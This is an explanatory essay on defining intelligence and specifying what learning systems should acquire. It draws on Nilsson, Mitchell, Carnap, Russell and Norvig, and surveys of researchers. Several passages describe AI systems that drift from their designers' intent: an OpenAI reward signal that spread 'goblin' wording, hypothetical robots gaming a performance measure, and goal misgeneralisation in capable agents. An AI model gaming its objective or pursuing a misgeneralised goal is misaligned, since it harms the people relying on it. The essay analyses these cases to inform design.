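# Defining intelligence and specifying what a learning algorithm should acquire

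## What it means to define intelligence and to train a learner

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to make machines intelligent, but the people who work on it have never agreed on what intelligence is. Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist who had spent fifty years in AI, acknowledged this in the preface to his history of the field, *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2009). He defined intelligence as the quality that enables an entity to "function appropriately and with foresight in its environment". He meant this broadly enough to include humans, animals and some machines. He placed them on a scale, with "smart cameras" near the bottom and people, who prove theorems and write histories, at the top. He thought there were really several scales, none with a sharp break, because functioning appropriately takes different abilities in different environments.

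Most current AI systems come from machine learning, in which engineers let a program adjust itself to examples or practice instead of writing out its behaviour by hand. To train a machine to have the quality Nilsson described, a programmer would have to turn "appropriately" into something a computer can calculate, perhaps a score or a set of examples of the right thing to do. She would also have to decide how heavily to weigh a consequence ten minutes away against an immediate one. Finally, she would have to choose an environment, because knowing what is appropriate in a chess game doesn't tell her how a machine should behave in a kitchen.

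### A robot that clears tables

A restaurant robot that clears tables is an example of an *agent*, which is anything that receives observations from an environment and chooses actions in it. The robot's observations are camera images and the pressure on its gripper, and its actions are movements of its arm and wheels. The *environment* is everything outside the agent that responds to its actions and supplies its observations, which here includes the table, the dishes, the floor and the diners. The robot's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed so far. A policy can be a few hundred hand-written instructions or a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers.

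Nobody can list all the arrangements of plates, half-full glasses, phones and elbows that the robot might meet on a table, so hand-written instructions can't cover them all. Dietterich (1996), in *Machine Learning*, recommended learning for situations like this, where it is impossible to anticipate at design time exactly how the system should behave. In Dietterich's account, the framework that the programmer provides and the program's later experience together determine its eventual behaviour. As a result, the programmer can no longer tell what the robot will do by reading her own code.

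One way to turn practice into improvement is *reward*, a number the agent receives after its actions. Training aims to raise the total reward. Suppose the robot earns 1 for each item that reaches the kitchen whole and loses 5 for each breakage. On one table, a wine glass leans against a plate. If the robot takes the plate first, it earns 1, but the glass rolls to the floor while the robot is away, for a total of 1 − 5 = −4. If it takes the glass first and then the plate, the total is 1 + 1 = 2. Both orders begin with a reward of 1, so a rule based only on the next reward would rank them equally, even though their totals differ by 6. Choosing the better order takes the *foresight* in Nilsson's sentence, which means choosing an action based on its expected later consequences.

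The robot's behavior may only resemble foresight. Training on total scores may give it a habit of taking glasses first but nothing inside it that predicts a fall. Whether such a habit counts as foresight depends on whether a system's inner workings matter to its intelligence, which is disputed. Training on totals also raises a practical difficulty that engineers call the credit-assignment problem. The loss of 5 arrives after dozens of small movements, with no indication of which one was the mistake. A training process can get around this by trying many sequences and making the high-scoring ones more likely. The robot may then learn to act well without working out what the reward was for.

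Suppose the robot has practised on 500 tables, and the restaurant needs it to handle the next one. *Generalisation* is performing well on cases that were not in the training experience. The 500 tables are not enough to ensure this, because countless policies agree on all 500 but differ on the 501st. Choosing among those policies requires a *prior*, which is what a system brings to a task before any experience of it, by design or by earlier training. The robot's prior might include a vision system that already recognises cups, and a design that treats a table the same way wherever it stands in the room. In the podcast *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell*, Mitchell, a computer scientist and textbook author, traces the point back to the philosopher David Hume, who argued that no one can generalise from examples without some additional assumption. In Hume's view, even the assumption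 that the future will resemble the past is a guess that people make out of habit.

Nilsson's definition does not require a machine to learn in order to be intelligent. A robot with a fixed set of rules would qualify to some degree, provided the rules worked. Pei Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University, does require learning. His *A General Theory of Intelligence* reserves the term "intelligent system" for one whose solutions to the same problem change as it gains experience. It classifies a program that always turns the same input into the same output, as the fixed-rule robot does, as "instinctive", along with many simpler animals.

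### Mitchell's definition of learning

Mitchell's 1997 textbook *Machine Learning* gives a standard definition of learning. As the Montana State University course notes *Introduction* present it, a program learns from experience E with respect to a class of tasks T and a performance measure P if its performance at the tasks in T, as measured by P, improves with E. For the robot, T is clearing restaurant tables, E is the 500 practice tables, and P might be the share of items that reach the kitchen unbroken. Measuring P before and after the practice shows whether the robot has learned.

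The University of Minnesota Duluth lecture slides *Intro to Machine Learning* list several alternatives to Mitchell's definition, and comparing them shows its appeal. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1985 that learning is "making useful changes in our minds", which leaves open what the changes are useful for and who decides. Herbert Simon, another founder, came closer to answering this in 1983 when he described learning as changes that let a system do the same task, or tasks from the same population, more effectively the next time. Another definition on the slides describes learning as constructing or modifying representations of experience, without mentioning improvement. Like ordinary speech, it allows for someone to learn something without benefiting from it. Mitchell's definition doesn't allow for this, but it provides a test that two people can both use even if they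 disagree about minds.

Mitchell's definition of learning is easy to satisfy. Riddle (1999), in University of Auckland teaching notes on the definition, considered a database whose users can update its entries. Its answers to queries improve with experience as users update it, so it learns under the definition. So does a program that merely stores old answers and looks them up. Riddle remarked that this raises the same issue as the question of what intelligence is. The parallel seems right, because in both cases a definition broad enough to cover everything people want to include also covers things they consider trivial.

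Riddle also stresses in the notes that the choice of P is very important, but the definition doesn't specify how to choose it. If P is the number of items cleared per minute, a robot that starts sweeping everything into a bin has learned. A robot that slows to one teaspoon every quarter of an hour has also learned if P is the share of items left unbroken. The choice of T matters just as much. After learning from games with weak opponents, Arthur Samuel's draughts program of the 1950s played better against them but worse against strong ones. Whether it had learned overall depends on which opponents ought to count, and no further fact about the program would settle that. Mitchell's definition makes "has it learned?" answerable once somebody has supplied E, T and P. It leaves open which tasks and which measure are worth choosing, and whether improvement on them would amount to intelligence.

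### What designers want, what they train for, and what they get

Mitchell's definition uses a single letter, P, for the standard of success, but anyone who trains a system has to keep track of three separate things. The *intended target* is what the designers want the learner to acquire, whether or not they can write it down. The *training objective* is the quantity that the learning algorithm raises or lowers, such as total reward or the error in predicting recorded examples. The *acquired behaviour* is what the trained system does, including in situations unlike its training.

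Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini made a similar division in the first post on the safety research blog of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018) announced the blog in September 2018. According to Analytics India Magazine's summary of the post, the "ideal specification" is what the designers want, the "design specification" is the blueprint they use to build the system, and the "revealed specification" is how the system behaves.

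All three differed from one another in an odd episode at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts that its models had begun to put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The company traced the habit to a feature that let users choose the chatbot's personality, and in particular to the "Nerdy" personality.

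OpenAI wanted the model to learn a manner of speaking. The system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before the user's message, described a playful and wise mentor who loves science and punctures pretension. To train this manner, OpenAI used a reward signal that scored the model's answers. Staff later compared answers to the same problems with and without creature words, and found that in 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the signal tended to give higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin". The training objective therefore rewarded playfulness and, unintentionally, the use of these words.

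The acquired behaviour was different again. OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet during training the creature words increased by nearly the same relative proportion in answers without the prompt. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, nearly eighty times as many per response as other answers. OpenAI attributes the spread beyond Nerdy answers to the reuse of some of the model's own answers, including ones that mentioned goblins, as examples to imitate in later training. GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy personality, used the words more than its predecessor. It was already in training by the time OpenAI had found the cause and removed the reward signal, so staff added an instruction to suppress mentions of goblins in Codex, the company's coding tool.

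This is OpenAI's account of its own product, and the part about transfer is an inference from two rates that rose together. A stricter test would be to train the same model again without the faulty reward and see whether the goblins disappeared everywhere, but OpenAI reports no such run. Even if the transfer explanation is wrong, there is still a gap between objective and behaviour, because the habit also appeared outside the Nerdy condition, where the reward did not apply.

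Even a correct reward may not close the gap. Suppose the restaurant robot's reward is now exactly right, so that it gains for each finished dish it removes and loses heavily for taking one that somebody is still eating from. In training, however, the diners have always left before the robot arrives. "Clear the finished dishes" and "clear every dish" therefore earn identical rewards at every practice table, and the heavy penalty never applies. On the first evening with customers still seated, the robot may handle the dishes skilfully but take away food they are still eating.

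*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) sets out conditions for this kind of failure without any claim about what a machine wants. Behaviour is "consistent with a goal" in a given setting if an observer can view it as achieving that goal there. In training, the behaviour is consistent with both the intended goal and another goal. In the new setting it is consistent only with the other goal, although the system is still capable of what the intended goal requires. The capability condition excludes plain incompetence, such as a robot dropping plates because it has never encountered a wet table, which is easier to notice. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of an agent that still avoids obstacles competently but navigates to the wrong place. It argues that this kind of failure might be more dangerous than incompetence, since an agent with its abilities intact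 can reach arbitrarily bad outcomes.

The programmer who began with Nilsson's sentence therefore has two tasks. First, she must define the quality she wants precisely enough that people could agree on whether a given system has it. Her choice of definition matters because, as Wang points out, the working definitions of AI now in use are not equivalent, and each leads to a different research objective. Second, she must specify the learning by putting the chosen quality into data or reward, and check the result in situations that training did not cover. The definition has to come first because a tester can't judge the robot's behaviour without having settled what it was meant to acquire.

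## Deciding what a definition has to do

A dictionary definition of "intelligence" doesn't give a programmer a goal she can build a robot to meet. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang distinguishes dictionary definitions from working definitions. A dictionary definition describes how people already use a word, which a survey can check. A working definition prescribes how a research team will use the word, and so fixes what the team is trying to build. Wang suggests that the dictionary definition of AI is whatever AI researchers have been doing. A journal editor can use that definition to decide whether a paper is on topic, but it would give a research project no direction.

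Wang took his standards for a good working definition from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who faced a similar problem with the word "probability" in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). Carnap's method, *explication*, replaces a vague everyday concept with a more exact one that serves a stated purpose. In a passage quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he called the old concept the explicandum and the new one the explicatum. Because the old concept is vague, Carnap thought it made no good sense to ask whether a replacement was right or wrong, only whether it was satisfactory and whether it was more satisfactory than a rival.

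The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* describes a step in explication that comes before anyone proposes a definition: using examples and informal explanations to identify which uses of the word matter and what the new concept is for. The logician Alfred Tarski, for instance, explicated "true" as it occurs in "true sentence", not in "true friend". Carnap found that this step resolved much of the dispute over probability. Some scholars meant the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, while others meant how often something happens in the long run, and they had been criticising one another's definitions as if they shared a concept. The same may be true of intelligence. A psychologist explaining why some pupils do better than others may have a different concept in mind from an engineer asking whether a robot could cope in an unfamiliar kitchen.

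### Carnap's four requirements

Carnap judged a proposed concept by its similarity to the old one, its exactness, its fruitfulness and its simplicity. His example was "fish", an everyday word that once covered roughly everything that lived in the sea, including whales and seals (Chen, 2026, *On the universal definition of intelligence*). Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept, which Carnap called *Piscis*, that excludes the mammals. *Piscis* is less similar to the old usage than "animal that lives in the sea" would have been, but zoologists accepted this because it was more useful in biology.

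Carnap's *similarity* requirement is loose. People must be able to use the new concept in most of the cases where they had used the old one, but the two can differ considerably. Chen points out that the time someone takes to run 100 metres fails even this requirement, because although it is exact and simple, nobody means that by intelligence. Wang argues that a definition must apply to ordinary human beings, or it would be about something else. It also shouldn't be one that only humans can meet, because that would rule out intelligent animals and machines without examining them. A definition still has to exclude some things. Wang notes that most people do not regard a program that sorts lists or does arithmetic as intelligent.

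*Exactness* concerns the rules for using the concept. The Cambridge Dictionary describes intelligence partly as the ability to understand and learn well. Chen objects that scientists haven't settled what "understand" means either, and that "learn well" may mean different things for a person and a machine. "Memory" has the same problem, since an engineer can add memory to a computer but not to a person. A mathematical formula helps but isn't enough. Wang points out that people still dispute how to apply the axioms of probability, even though the axioms are completely precise.

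A concept is *fruitful* if people can use it to state many general laws. Carnap thought numerical concepts were usually the most fruitful, so "temperature" improves on "warmer", which improves on "warm". He warned that psychologists had sometimes defined a quantity by an exact description of a test, failed to find laws connecting the scores with anything else, and discarded it. Because a definition's fruitfulness becomes clear only over years, Chen looks for two early signs: whether researchers have the resources to run the test, and whether a subject that does better on it also tends to do better in similar situations outside it. Wang, who wants to build a machine, asks whether a designer could use the definition to decide which features of human intelligence to reproduce and which to ignore.

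*Simplicity* comes last. Carnap used it mainly to choose between concepts that did about equally well on everything else.

These requirements conflict. Wang compares the final choice to a weighted sum in which each researcher sets the weights subjectively. Chen also looks for the best balance, but rejects any definition that is seriously deficient in even one requirement. In an invented example, definition A is a score on a fixed test, and definition B is the ability to cope with a wide range of situations. A gets 9 out of 10 for exactness and 5 for similarity, B gets 4 and 8, and they tie on the other requirements. If exactness and similarity have equal weight, A wins by 7 to 6. If exactness has a quarter of the weight and similarity three quarters, A gets 0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 5 = 6 and B gets 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 8 = 7, so B wins. A rule like Chen's with a pass mark of 5 would reject B under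 any weighting because of its 4 for exactness.

Nobody has a real scale for such marks, so the arithmetic can't settle a dispute, but it shows how two people could agree on every fact about two definitions and still choose differently. Wang and Chen started from the same four requirements and ended with different definitions. Wang's is based on adapting with too little knowledge and too few resources, and Chen's is based on prediction.

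### How the purpose changes the weights

A school that wants to rank its applicants can prioritize an exact definition of intelligence over a broad one. Every applicant can read and take the same written test, so it hardly matters that the definition doesn't cover dogs or infants. The psychologist Edwin Boring made the same trade-off in 1923, when he wrote that intelligence is what the tests test. He admitted that this definition was narrow but defended it as the only starting point for a rigorous discussion of the tests.

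Even among tests for people, a modest change of purpose can matter a great deal. Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, recounts that the French psychologist Alfred Binet developed his 1905 test to find children so far behind that they needed special education. He did not design it to make fine distinctions, but American psychologists soon adapted it to rank people in general. A test that can identify the children who are struggling most may still be too coarse to rank the others.

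Similarity matters more again when we compare people with machines, because the word has to keep its meaning when the subject changes. Chen wants "she is more intelligent than he" to use the same concept as a comparison between two AI systems. Test scores are a weak basis for such comparisons. In Chen's example, an AI system trained on material from the test may outscore another system while being worse at other things. Training datasets are now so large that it is hard to check whether they include test material.

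*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* rejects the assumption, common in discussions of AI progress, that all intelligent beings fall roughly on one line from less to more. If AI is a strange kind of intelligence, even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at tasks that look obvious to people. A machine could therefore make silly mistakes despite having outstanding general intelligence, or get an excellent IQ score without having broad abilities. On this view, it is better to compare a person with a machine using a profile of abilities than a rank.

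A definition meant to guide research can start out fairly inexact as long as it directs effort. Wang complains that the conceptions of AI's founders were too vague even for this. Marvin Minsky's "ability to solve hard problems", for example, didn't specify which problems, and researchers never agreed on benchmarks or milestones. Even an exact measure can misdirect researchers. Chen repeats Wang's worry that scientists who used IQ scores as their only measure would train systems on each subtest separately and neglect generalisation.

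A definition in a contract needs a threshold that an outsider can apply. OpenAI's charter describes artificial general intelligence (AGI), a label for AI with broad abilities, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Two companies could disagree about what counts as "most". OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft treated AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, according to documents reported on by The Information and discussed in Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*.

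The essay calls this a category mistake, since economic value depends on what people want and can change while the system stays the same. That objection seems decisive against using the figure to define intelligence. The figure makes more sense as a contractual trigger because accountants can check profits, although people can still dispute what a system "could generate" until the money has come in. A threshold written for a contract becomes misleading when someone treats it as evidence of what a machine can do.

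### What experts say they mean

Judging similarity requires some idea of what people already mean by "intelligence", and psychologists have held two well-known symposia on the question. In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* published the views of fourteen psychologists. Lewis Terman, who had revised Binet's test for American use, called intelligence the ability to carry on abstract thinking. Herbert Woodrow called it "the capacity to acquire capacity". In 1986 Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman asked about two dozen researchers for *What Is Intelligence?* and got roughly as many definitions. Adapting to the environment and higher-level thinking were prominent in both years. The 1986 contributors paid much more attention to metacognition, a person's knowledge and control of their own thinking.

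In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) assembled 70-odd definitions, 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. They were more optimistic, and thought that many of these definitions amounted to the same thing in different words. They picked out three recurring features: intelligence is a property of an individual agent interacting with its environment, it relates to the agent's ability to succeed at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. They combined these into their own definition, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

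The collection gives this synthesis less support than its size suggests. Legg and Hutter had already constructed a formal definition of the same kind, and they don't report how many entries share each feature. Ten of the 18 definitions from AI researchers mention a goal, end or objective, while only about five of the 35 from psychologists mention one or refer to acting purposefully. Psychologists more often wrote about learning, reasoning or adjusting to new situations. One, M. E. Haggerty, simply listed faculties such as sensation, memory and judgement. The emphasis on goals seems to reflect how AI researchers think of intelligence more than a view the two fields share.

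Goals also have a smaller place in a recent survey. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports complete answers from 303 researchers in fields including language technology, machine learning, neuroscience and linguistics. Respondents read ten criteria with short explanations and marked which were relevant to their own use of "intelligence". Generalisation came first with 86%, followed by adaptability and reasoning with 83% each. Learning or acquiring knowledge got 79%, planning 70%, and achieving goals only 55%. Having a body in a physical environment came last with 23%. Højer and colleagues found few significant differences between occupations, career stages or fields.

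Some of this agreement comes from the questionnaire. Højer and colleagues drew their ten criteria partly from Legg and Hutter's collection, so the survey is not an independent check on that collection. They also explained adaptability partly as handling novel tasks, and generalisation as successfully handling new types of data and situations. These explanations overlap, and the same people tended to tick both criteria (the correlation was 0.45, the highest for any pair), so respondents may have been endorsing nearly the same idea twice. They could also tick any number of criteria without ranking them, so two people with identical answers might still disagree about whether a system that reasons well but adapts badly is intelligent.

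Højer and colleagues also asked whether current systems based on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, were intelligent, and 29% of respondents agreed. Only 16.2% described building intelligent systems as one of their research goals, and this group was more likely to agree. Of those who answered, 240 worked or studied in academia and 59 worked in industry, with most employed in north-western Europe or North America. Many people gave up after the opening questions about themselves. The researchers recruited through mailing lists, social media and research groups in their own networks. Because the respondents were volunteers recruited this way, the 29% figure is only a rough guide to what AI researchers as a whole think. The answers were collected between November 2024 and January 2025, so they can't show what the same people would think of the systems of late 2026. Their views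 on what intelligence involves are probably less dated, since new products don't bear on them directly.

### Five cases to try a definition on

People who agree that intelligence involves adaptability can still disagree about whether a particular machine is intelligent, so it helps to test a definition on a few difficult cases before using it.

A *thermostat* measures a room's temperature and turns the heating on or off. It is an agent with something like a goal, which it usually achieves, but few people would call it intelligent. A *calculator* is better than nearly everyone at arithmetic, which once required an educated person. An *infant* can do very little but is learning fast. An *expert who can no longer learn*, perhaps because of a brain injury, still diagnoses patients or plays chess superbly. A *table of stored answers* responds to each question it might be asked by looking up a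 good reply.

The table below applies three simple definitions to them: Boring's, Roger Schank's, and Legg and Hutter's informal one. Legg and Hutter quote Schank, an AI researcher, as saying that intelligence means getting better over time.

| Case | What the tests test (Boring) | Getting better over time (Schank) | Achieving goals in many environments (Legg and Hutter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No score | None | Very little: one goal, one kind of setting |
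| Calculator | No score as a test-taker, though it gets the sums right | None | Very little |
| Infant | No score | A great deal | Little at present |
| Expert who can no longer learn | Possibly high | None | High in familiar settings, low where success requires learning |
| Table of stored answers | Perfect, if it holds the questions | None | As wide as the table |

Each definition gives at least one answer that most people would find strange. Boring's gives the infant no score, and as Chen notes, it also leaves out adults who can't read or communicate well enough to take the test. Schank's rates the expert and the thermostat equally. Legg and Hutter's puts the infant near the bottom, unless the measure runs long enough to count what the child can do as an adult. Under their definition, a large enough lookup table could also be very intelligent, which some people accept and others regard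 as absurd.

A definition can be acceptable even if it gives a strange answer, as when zoologists accepted that whales are not fish. Someone hiring a diagnostician may not mind much that the expert has stopped learning, but someone choosing a household robot that will meet new homes every week would see that as a serious defect. In *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, Djordjevic (2026) avoids a single verdict by measuring separately how efficiently a system gains useful knowledge and how widely it succeeds with the knowledge it has. A trained system that has stopped learning scores zero on the first measure but may still do very well on the second.

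Djordjevic also works through a toy version of the stored-answers case. One program learns the rule that links a signal to the correct action, while another memorises every combination of that signal with an irrelevant one. Both are perfect in training. Across 1,000 simulated environments with varying amounts of irrelevant signal, the rule-learner scores 1.00 for breadth of success and the memoriser 0.54. Djordjevic designed the example to separate the two programs, so it isn't evidence about real systems.

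### The case for dropping the word

Given so many definitions, each with its own odd results, one might give up the word "intelligence". Tim Crane, a philosopher of mind whom Arnold (2026) interviewed for *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, gives one reason for doing so. He regards intelligence as an evaluative concept, like being moral or rational. To call people intelligent is to judge how well they think or act, and that judgement depends on the context. Someone may be poor at logic but very perceptive about other people. Crane concludes that intelligence has no hidden nature for scientists to discover and then program into a computer, and that no single scale ranks people, animals and machines. He considers it a narrow stipulation to use "intelligence" to mean performance on IQ tests.

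Curry, in *IQ tests are back and as dangerous as ever*, comes closer to recommending other words. He argues that "intelligent" can be accurate but is rarely the best description, because a more precise word is always available. Calling a relative "quick-witted" means something different from calling them "sensible", and a person can be one without being the other. When a politician calls an ally intelligent, listeners may assume the ally has both qualities.

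The history of the word gives a moral reason for caution. Cave calls intelligence a "thick" concept, one that evaluates as well as describes, and traces how people used claims about mental ability to justify power. Aristotle argued that those who lacked reason were slaves by nature, and European colonisers later made similar arguments about the people whose land they took. Francis Galton, who tried to show that mental ability was inherited, coined the term "eugenics". During the First World War, American psychologists gave IQ tests to 1.75 million army recruits. One of them, Carl Brigham, used the results in 1923 to rank European and Black Americans by supposed racial type. He later admitted that his analysis was baseless, but Cave writes that by then his work had contributed to segregation and stricter immigration laws.

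Cave nevertheless calls it "quixotic" to suggest abandoning the term, and the history he recounts shows one reason why a new word might not help much. Brigham also created the SAT, the American college entrance test, whose name originally referred to "aptitude". According to Cave, Brigham meant the test to keep the leading universities predominantly white. Replacing "intelligence" with "aptitude" did nothing to prevent that. The purpose of the ranking and who got to choose it mattered more than the word. People can question a purpose more easily when its author has to state it.

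Stating a purpose also answers much of Crane's objection. An explication is a stipulation, as Crane says of the IQ definition, and people can judge it by whether it serves its purpose rather than whether it uncovers a hidden nature. An engineer can define intelligence as a robot's success in unfamiliar kitchens, measure that, and be right or wrong about which robot has more of it, without discovering what intelligence really is.

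Someone who defines a word in one sense may still draw conclusions using another. The philosopher Peter Strawson made a related complaint about Carnap's whole method, saying that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap replied, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear once someone states them precisely. That reply works among specialists who keep to the new meaning, but less well when a company announces that its product is intelligent, because the public will hear the word in its ordinary sense, which implies praise. A practical safeguard is to replace the word with its definition and check whether the conclusion still follows. For example, "This robot is more intelligent, so we can leave it alone with customers" may sound reasonable. But if "more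 intelligent" means that the robot cleared more tables in unfamiliar restaurants, the conclusion doesn't follow, because there may have been no customers at those tables.

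## Choosing among the textbook definitions of artificial intelligence

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig compared other people's definitions of AI before settling on their own in their widely used textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The opening chapter of the third edition (2010), *Introduction*, sorts eight definitions by whether they concern thought or behaviour, and by whether they measure success against human performance or against an ideal called rationality, which means doing the "right thing" given what the system knows.

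| | Human standard | Ideal standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Thought** | Haugeland (1985): "machines with minds, in the full and literal sense". Bellman (1978): automating "activities that we associate with human thinking" | Charniak and McDermott (1985): studying "mental faculties through the use of computational models". Winston (1992): studying "the computations that make it possible to perceive, reason, and act" |
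| **Behaviour** | Kurzweil (1990): machines that perform "functions that require intelligence when performed by people". Rich and Knight (1991): making computers do "things at which, at the moment, people are better" | Poole and colleagues (1998): "the design of intelligent agents". Nilsson (1998): "intelligent behavior in artifacts" |

The quoted words don't always show where a definition belongs. Winston's definition mentions acting but is in the row for thought, and Nilsson's phrase doesn't mention an ideal. Russell and Norvig presumably also relied on what they knew of each author's wider work.

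The designer of a table-clearing robot would have a different job under each definition. To reproduce human thought, she would need evidence of how waiters decide what to pick up. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon worked this way on their General Problem Solver in 1961, when they compared the program's reasoning steps with those of people solving the same problems. To reproduce human behaviour, she could film waiters and train the robot to match them, even in how often they break things. For ideal thought, she would work on getting the robot to draw correct conclusions from facts about glasses and gravity, and might never build an arm. For ideal behaviour, she would need a score for how well the robot clears a table, and could accept any method that raised it.

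### Why Russell and Norvig chose rational action

Russell and Norvig chose ideal behaviour. Their *rational agent* acts to achieve the best outcome or, under uncertainty, the best expected outcome. An expected outcome is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood. They preferred ideal behaviour to ideal thought because reasoning is only one way of acting well. Someone who touches a hot stove, for example, usually does better to recoil by reflex than to deliberate.

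Russell and Norvig preferred rationality to the human standards because it has an exact mathematical definition, from which an engineer can sometimes derive a design and prove that it meets the standard. Human behaviour is much harder to work from because it suits one particular environment and is "the sum total of all the things that humans do". They add that aircraft designers succeeded once they stopped imitating birds and studied aerodynamics.

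*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (4th ed., 2020) states in its opening section, "What Is AI?", that the rational-agent approach has prevailed for most of the field's history. Other subjects use the same pattern: a controller minimises a cost, a statistician minimises a loss and an economist's decision maker maximises utility. In Carnap's terms, the rational-agent definition is exact and fruitful but gives up some similarity to ordinary usage, since few people would call a reflex intelligent.

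Perfect rationality is not achievable for any complicated task. A robot facing 20 items can remove them in 20 × 19 × … × 1 different orders, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Checking a billion orders a second, it would need about 77 years to find the best one. Russell and Norvig therefore qualify their standard with *limited rationality*, which means acting appropriately when there isn't time for all the computation one might like. This is close to what Simon called *bounded rationality*.

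A robot with limited time might take the tallest glass first. Programmers call this kind of shortcut a heuristic. *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (Rapaport, 2020) defines a heuristic for one problem as an algorithm for a different problem whose solution is "good enough" for the original. Finding the tallest of 20 items takes 19 comparisons. That is a different problem from finding the safest order in which to take them, but solving it may prevent most of the breakages.

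Allowing for a robot's limits makes the standard fairer. An evaluator asks whether the robot did well given its cameras, its processor and perhaps two seconds to decide, rather than whether it chose the best action. But as Rapaport acknowledges, what counts as good enough is subjective, so the bounded standard loses some of the precision that made rationality attractive.

### Nilsson's definition on a cold night

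Nilsson's later definition, functioning "appropriately and with foresight in its environment", also belongs with ideal behaviour. "Appropriately" presupposes a goal, since opening a window is appropriate for someone who wants fresh air but not for someone trying to keep the heat in. Nilsson doesn't specify whose goal counts or where it comes from. In a 1976 passage that Wang quotes, Newell and Simon were more explicit and wanted behaviour "appropriate to the ends of the system", within some limits of speed and complexity. But they didn't ask where the ends come from either. The omission is as old as Aristotle, whom Russell and Norvig quote as saying that we deliberate about means and not ends, as a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal.

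A heating system shows what "foresight" adds. Suppose a homeowner wants a room to stay between 18 and 20 degrees. The heating can add up to 2 degrees an hour. The room normally loses 1 degree an hour, but it would lose 3 during a frost between midnight and 4 a.m.

A thermostat responds only to the present temperature. It holds the room at 20 until midnight and then runs the heating at full power, but the room still cools by 1 degree an hour, reaches 16 at 4 a.m. and doesn't get back to 18 until 6 a.m. On the hourly readings, the room is too cold by 1 degree at 3 a.m., 2 degrees at 4 a.m. and 1 degree at 5 a.m., a total of 4.

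A predictive controller uses the forecast and turns the heating up fully at 10 p.m. The room reaches 22 degrees at midnight and falls to 18 by 4 a.m., so it never gets too cold. It is too warm by 1 degree at 11 p.m., 2 degrees at midnight and 1 degree at 1 a.m. These errors also add up to 4 degrees. Both systems use the same amount of heat by 8 a.m., although in a real house the warmer room would lose heat faster.

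Which system did better depends on the owner's preferences. If a degree of cold bothers her three times as much as a degree of excess warmth, the thermostat's night gets a penalty of 12 and the preheated night gets a penalty of 4. If she minds them equally, the two nights are equally bad.

Now suppose the chance of frost is only 50%. Preheating still carries a penalty of 4, because the room is too warm around midnight whether or not the frost comes. Waiting carries no penalty on a mild night. For an owner who hates the cold, the expected penalty for waiting is half of 12, or 6, so the system should preheat. For an owner who minds cold and warmth equally, it is half of 4, or 2, so the system should wait. The house and the forecast are the same in both cases, so a system that can predict the 50% chance of frost still needs to get the weight of 3 from the owner.

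The word "entity" lets Nilsson put animals and machines on the same scale as people, and an entity can have more or less foresight. One controller might look two hours ahead, while another looks a week ahead and orders fuel before a snowstorm. So Nilsson included some control engineering, the discipline behind thermostats, in his history of the field.

A designer following Nilsson would train the controller on nights that look alike at 10 p.m. but turn out differently, and would score each night as a whole. She would need mild nights as well as frosty ones, because in a frost a timer that starts the heating at 10 p.m. every evening would do as well as the predictive controller. The timer would succeed there only because its installer had foresight.

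### When the machine does not know the objective

In their fourth edition, Russell and Norvig treat the lack of a rule for weighing competing goals as a problem for the whole rational-agent approach. They call the approach "probably not the right model in the long run", because it assumes that people will give the machine a fully specified objective. That assumption holds for chess, where the rules supply the objective, but not for driving. A self-driving car with a strict goal of safety would have to stay in the garage, since every road carries some risk. Somebody therefore has to decide how much risk a faster journey is worth and how much the car may annoy other drivers. Russell and Norvig call the difficulty of matching the machine's objective to our true preferences the *value alignment problem*. They favour a machine that pursues people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those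 objectives are, which gives it a reason to ask people what they want.

Suppose the heating controller assigns equal probability to the two kinds of owner. With a 50% chance of frost, waiting has an expected loss of 2 for the owner who minds both equally and 6 for the owner who hates the cold, an average of 4. Preheating also has a loss of 4, so neither option is better. If the controller asks first, it can wait for the first owner, with a loss of 2, and preheat for the second, with a loss of 4. The average falls to 3, so asking is worthwhile if the nuisance adds less than 1. A controller with a fixed weight of 3 would preheat for every owner and gain nothing by asking.

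Under the new model, the designer must still choose whose preferences the machine should learn. If a tenant feels the cold and a landlord pays for the heating, asking one of them doesn't reveal what the other wants.

### Four more definitions and the five test cases

*What is Artificial Intelligence?*, the opening section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook (2023), lists four aspects of acting intelligently. An intelligent agent does what is appropriate for its circumstances, goals, and perceptual and computational limitations. It also considers short-term and long-term consequences, learns from experience, and adapts to changing environments and goals.

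In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Marvin Minsky, in a 1968 preface that Rapaport quotes, described AI as making machines do "things that would require intelligence if done by men". Elaine Rich and Kevin Knight defined AI in 1991 as the study of how to make computers do things at which people are currently better.

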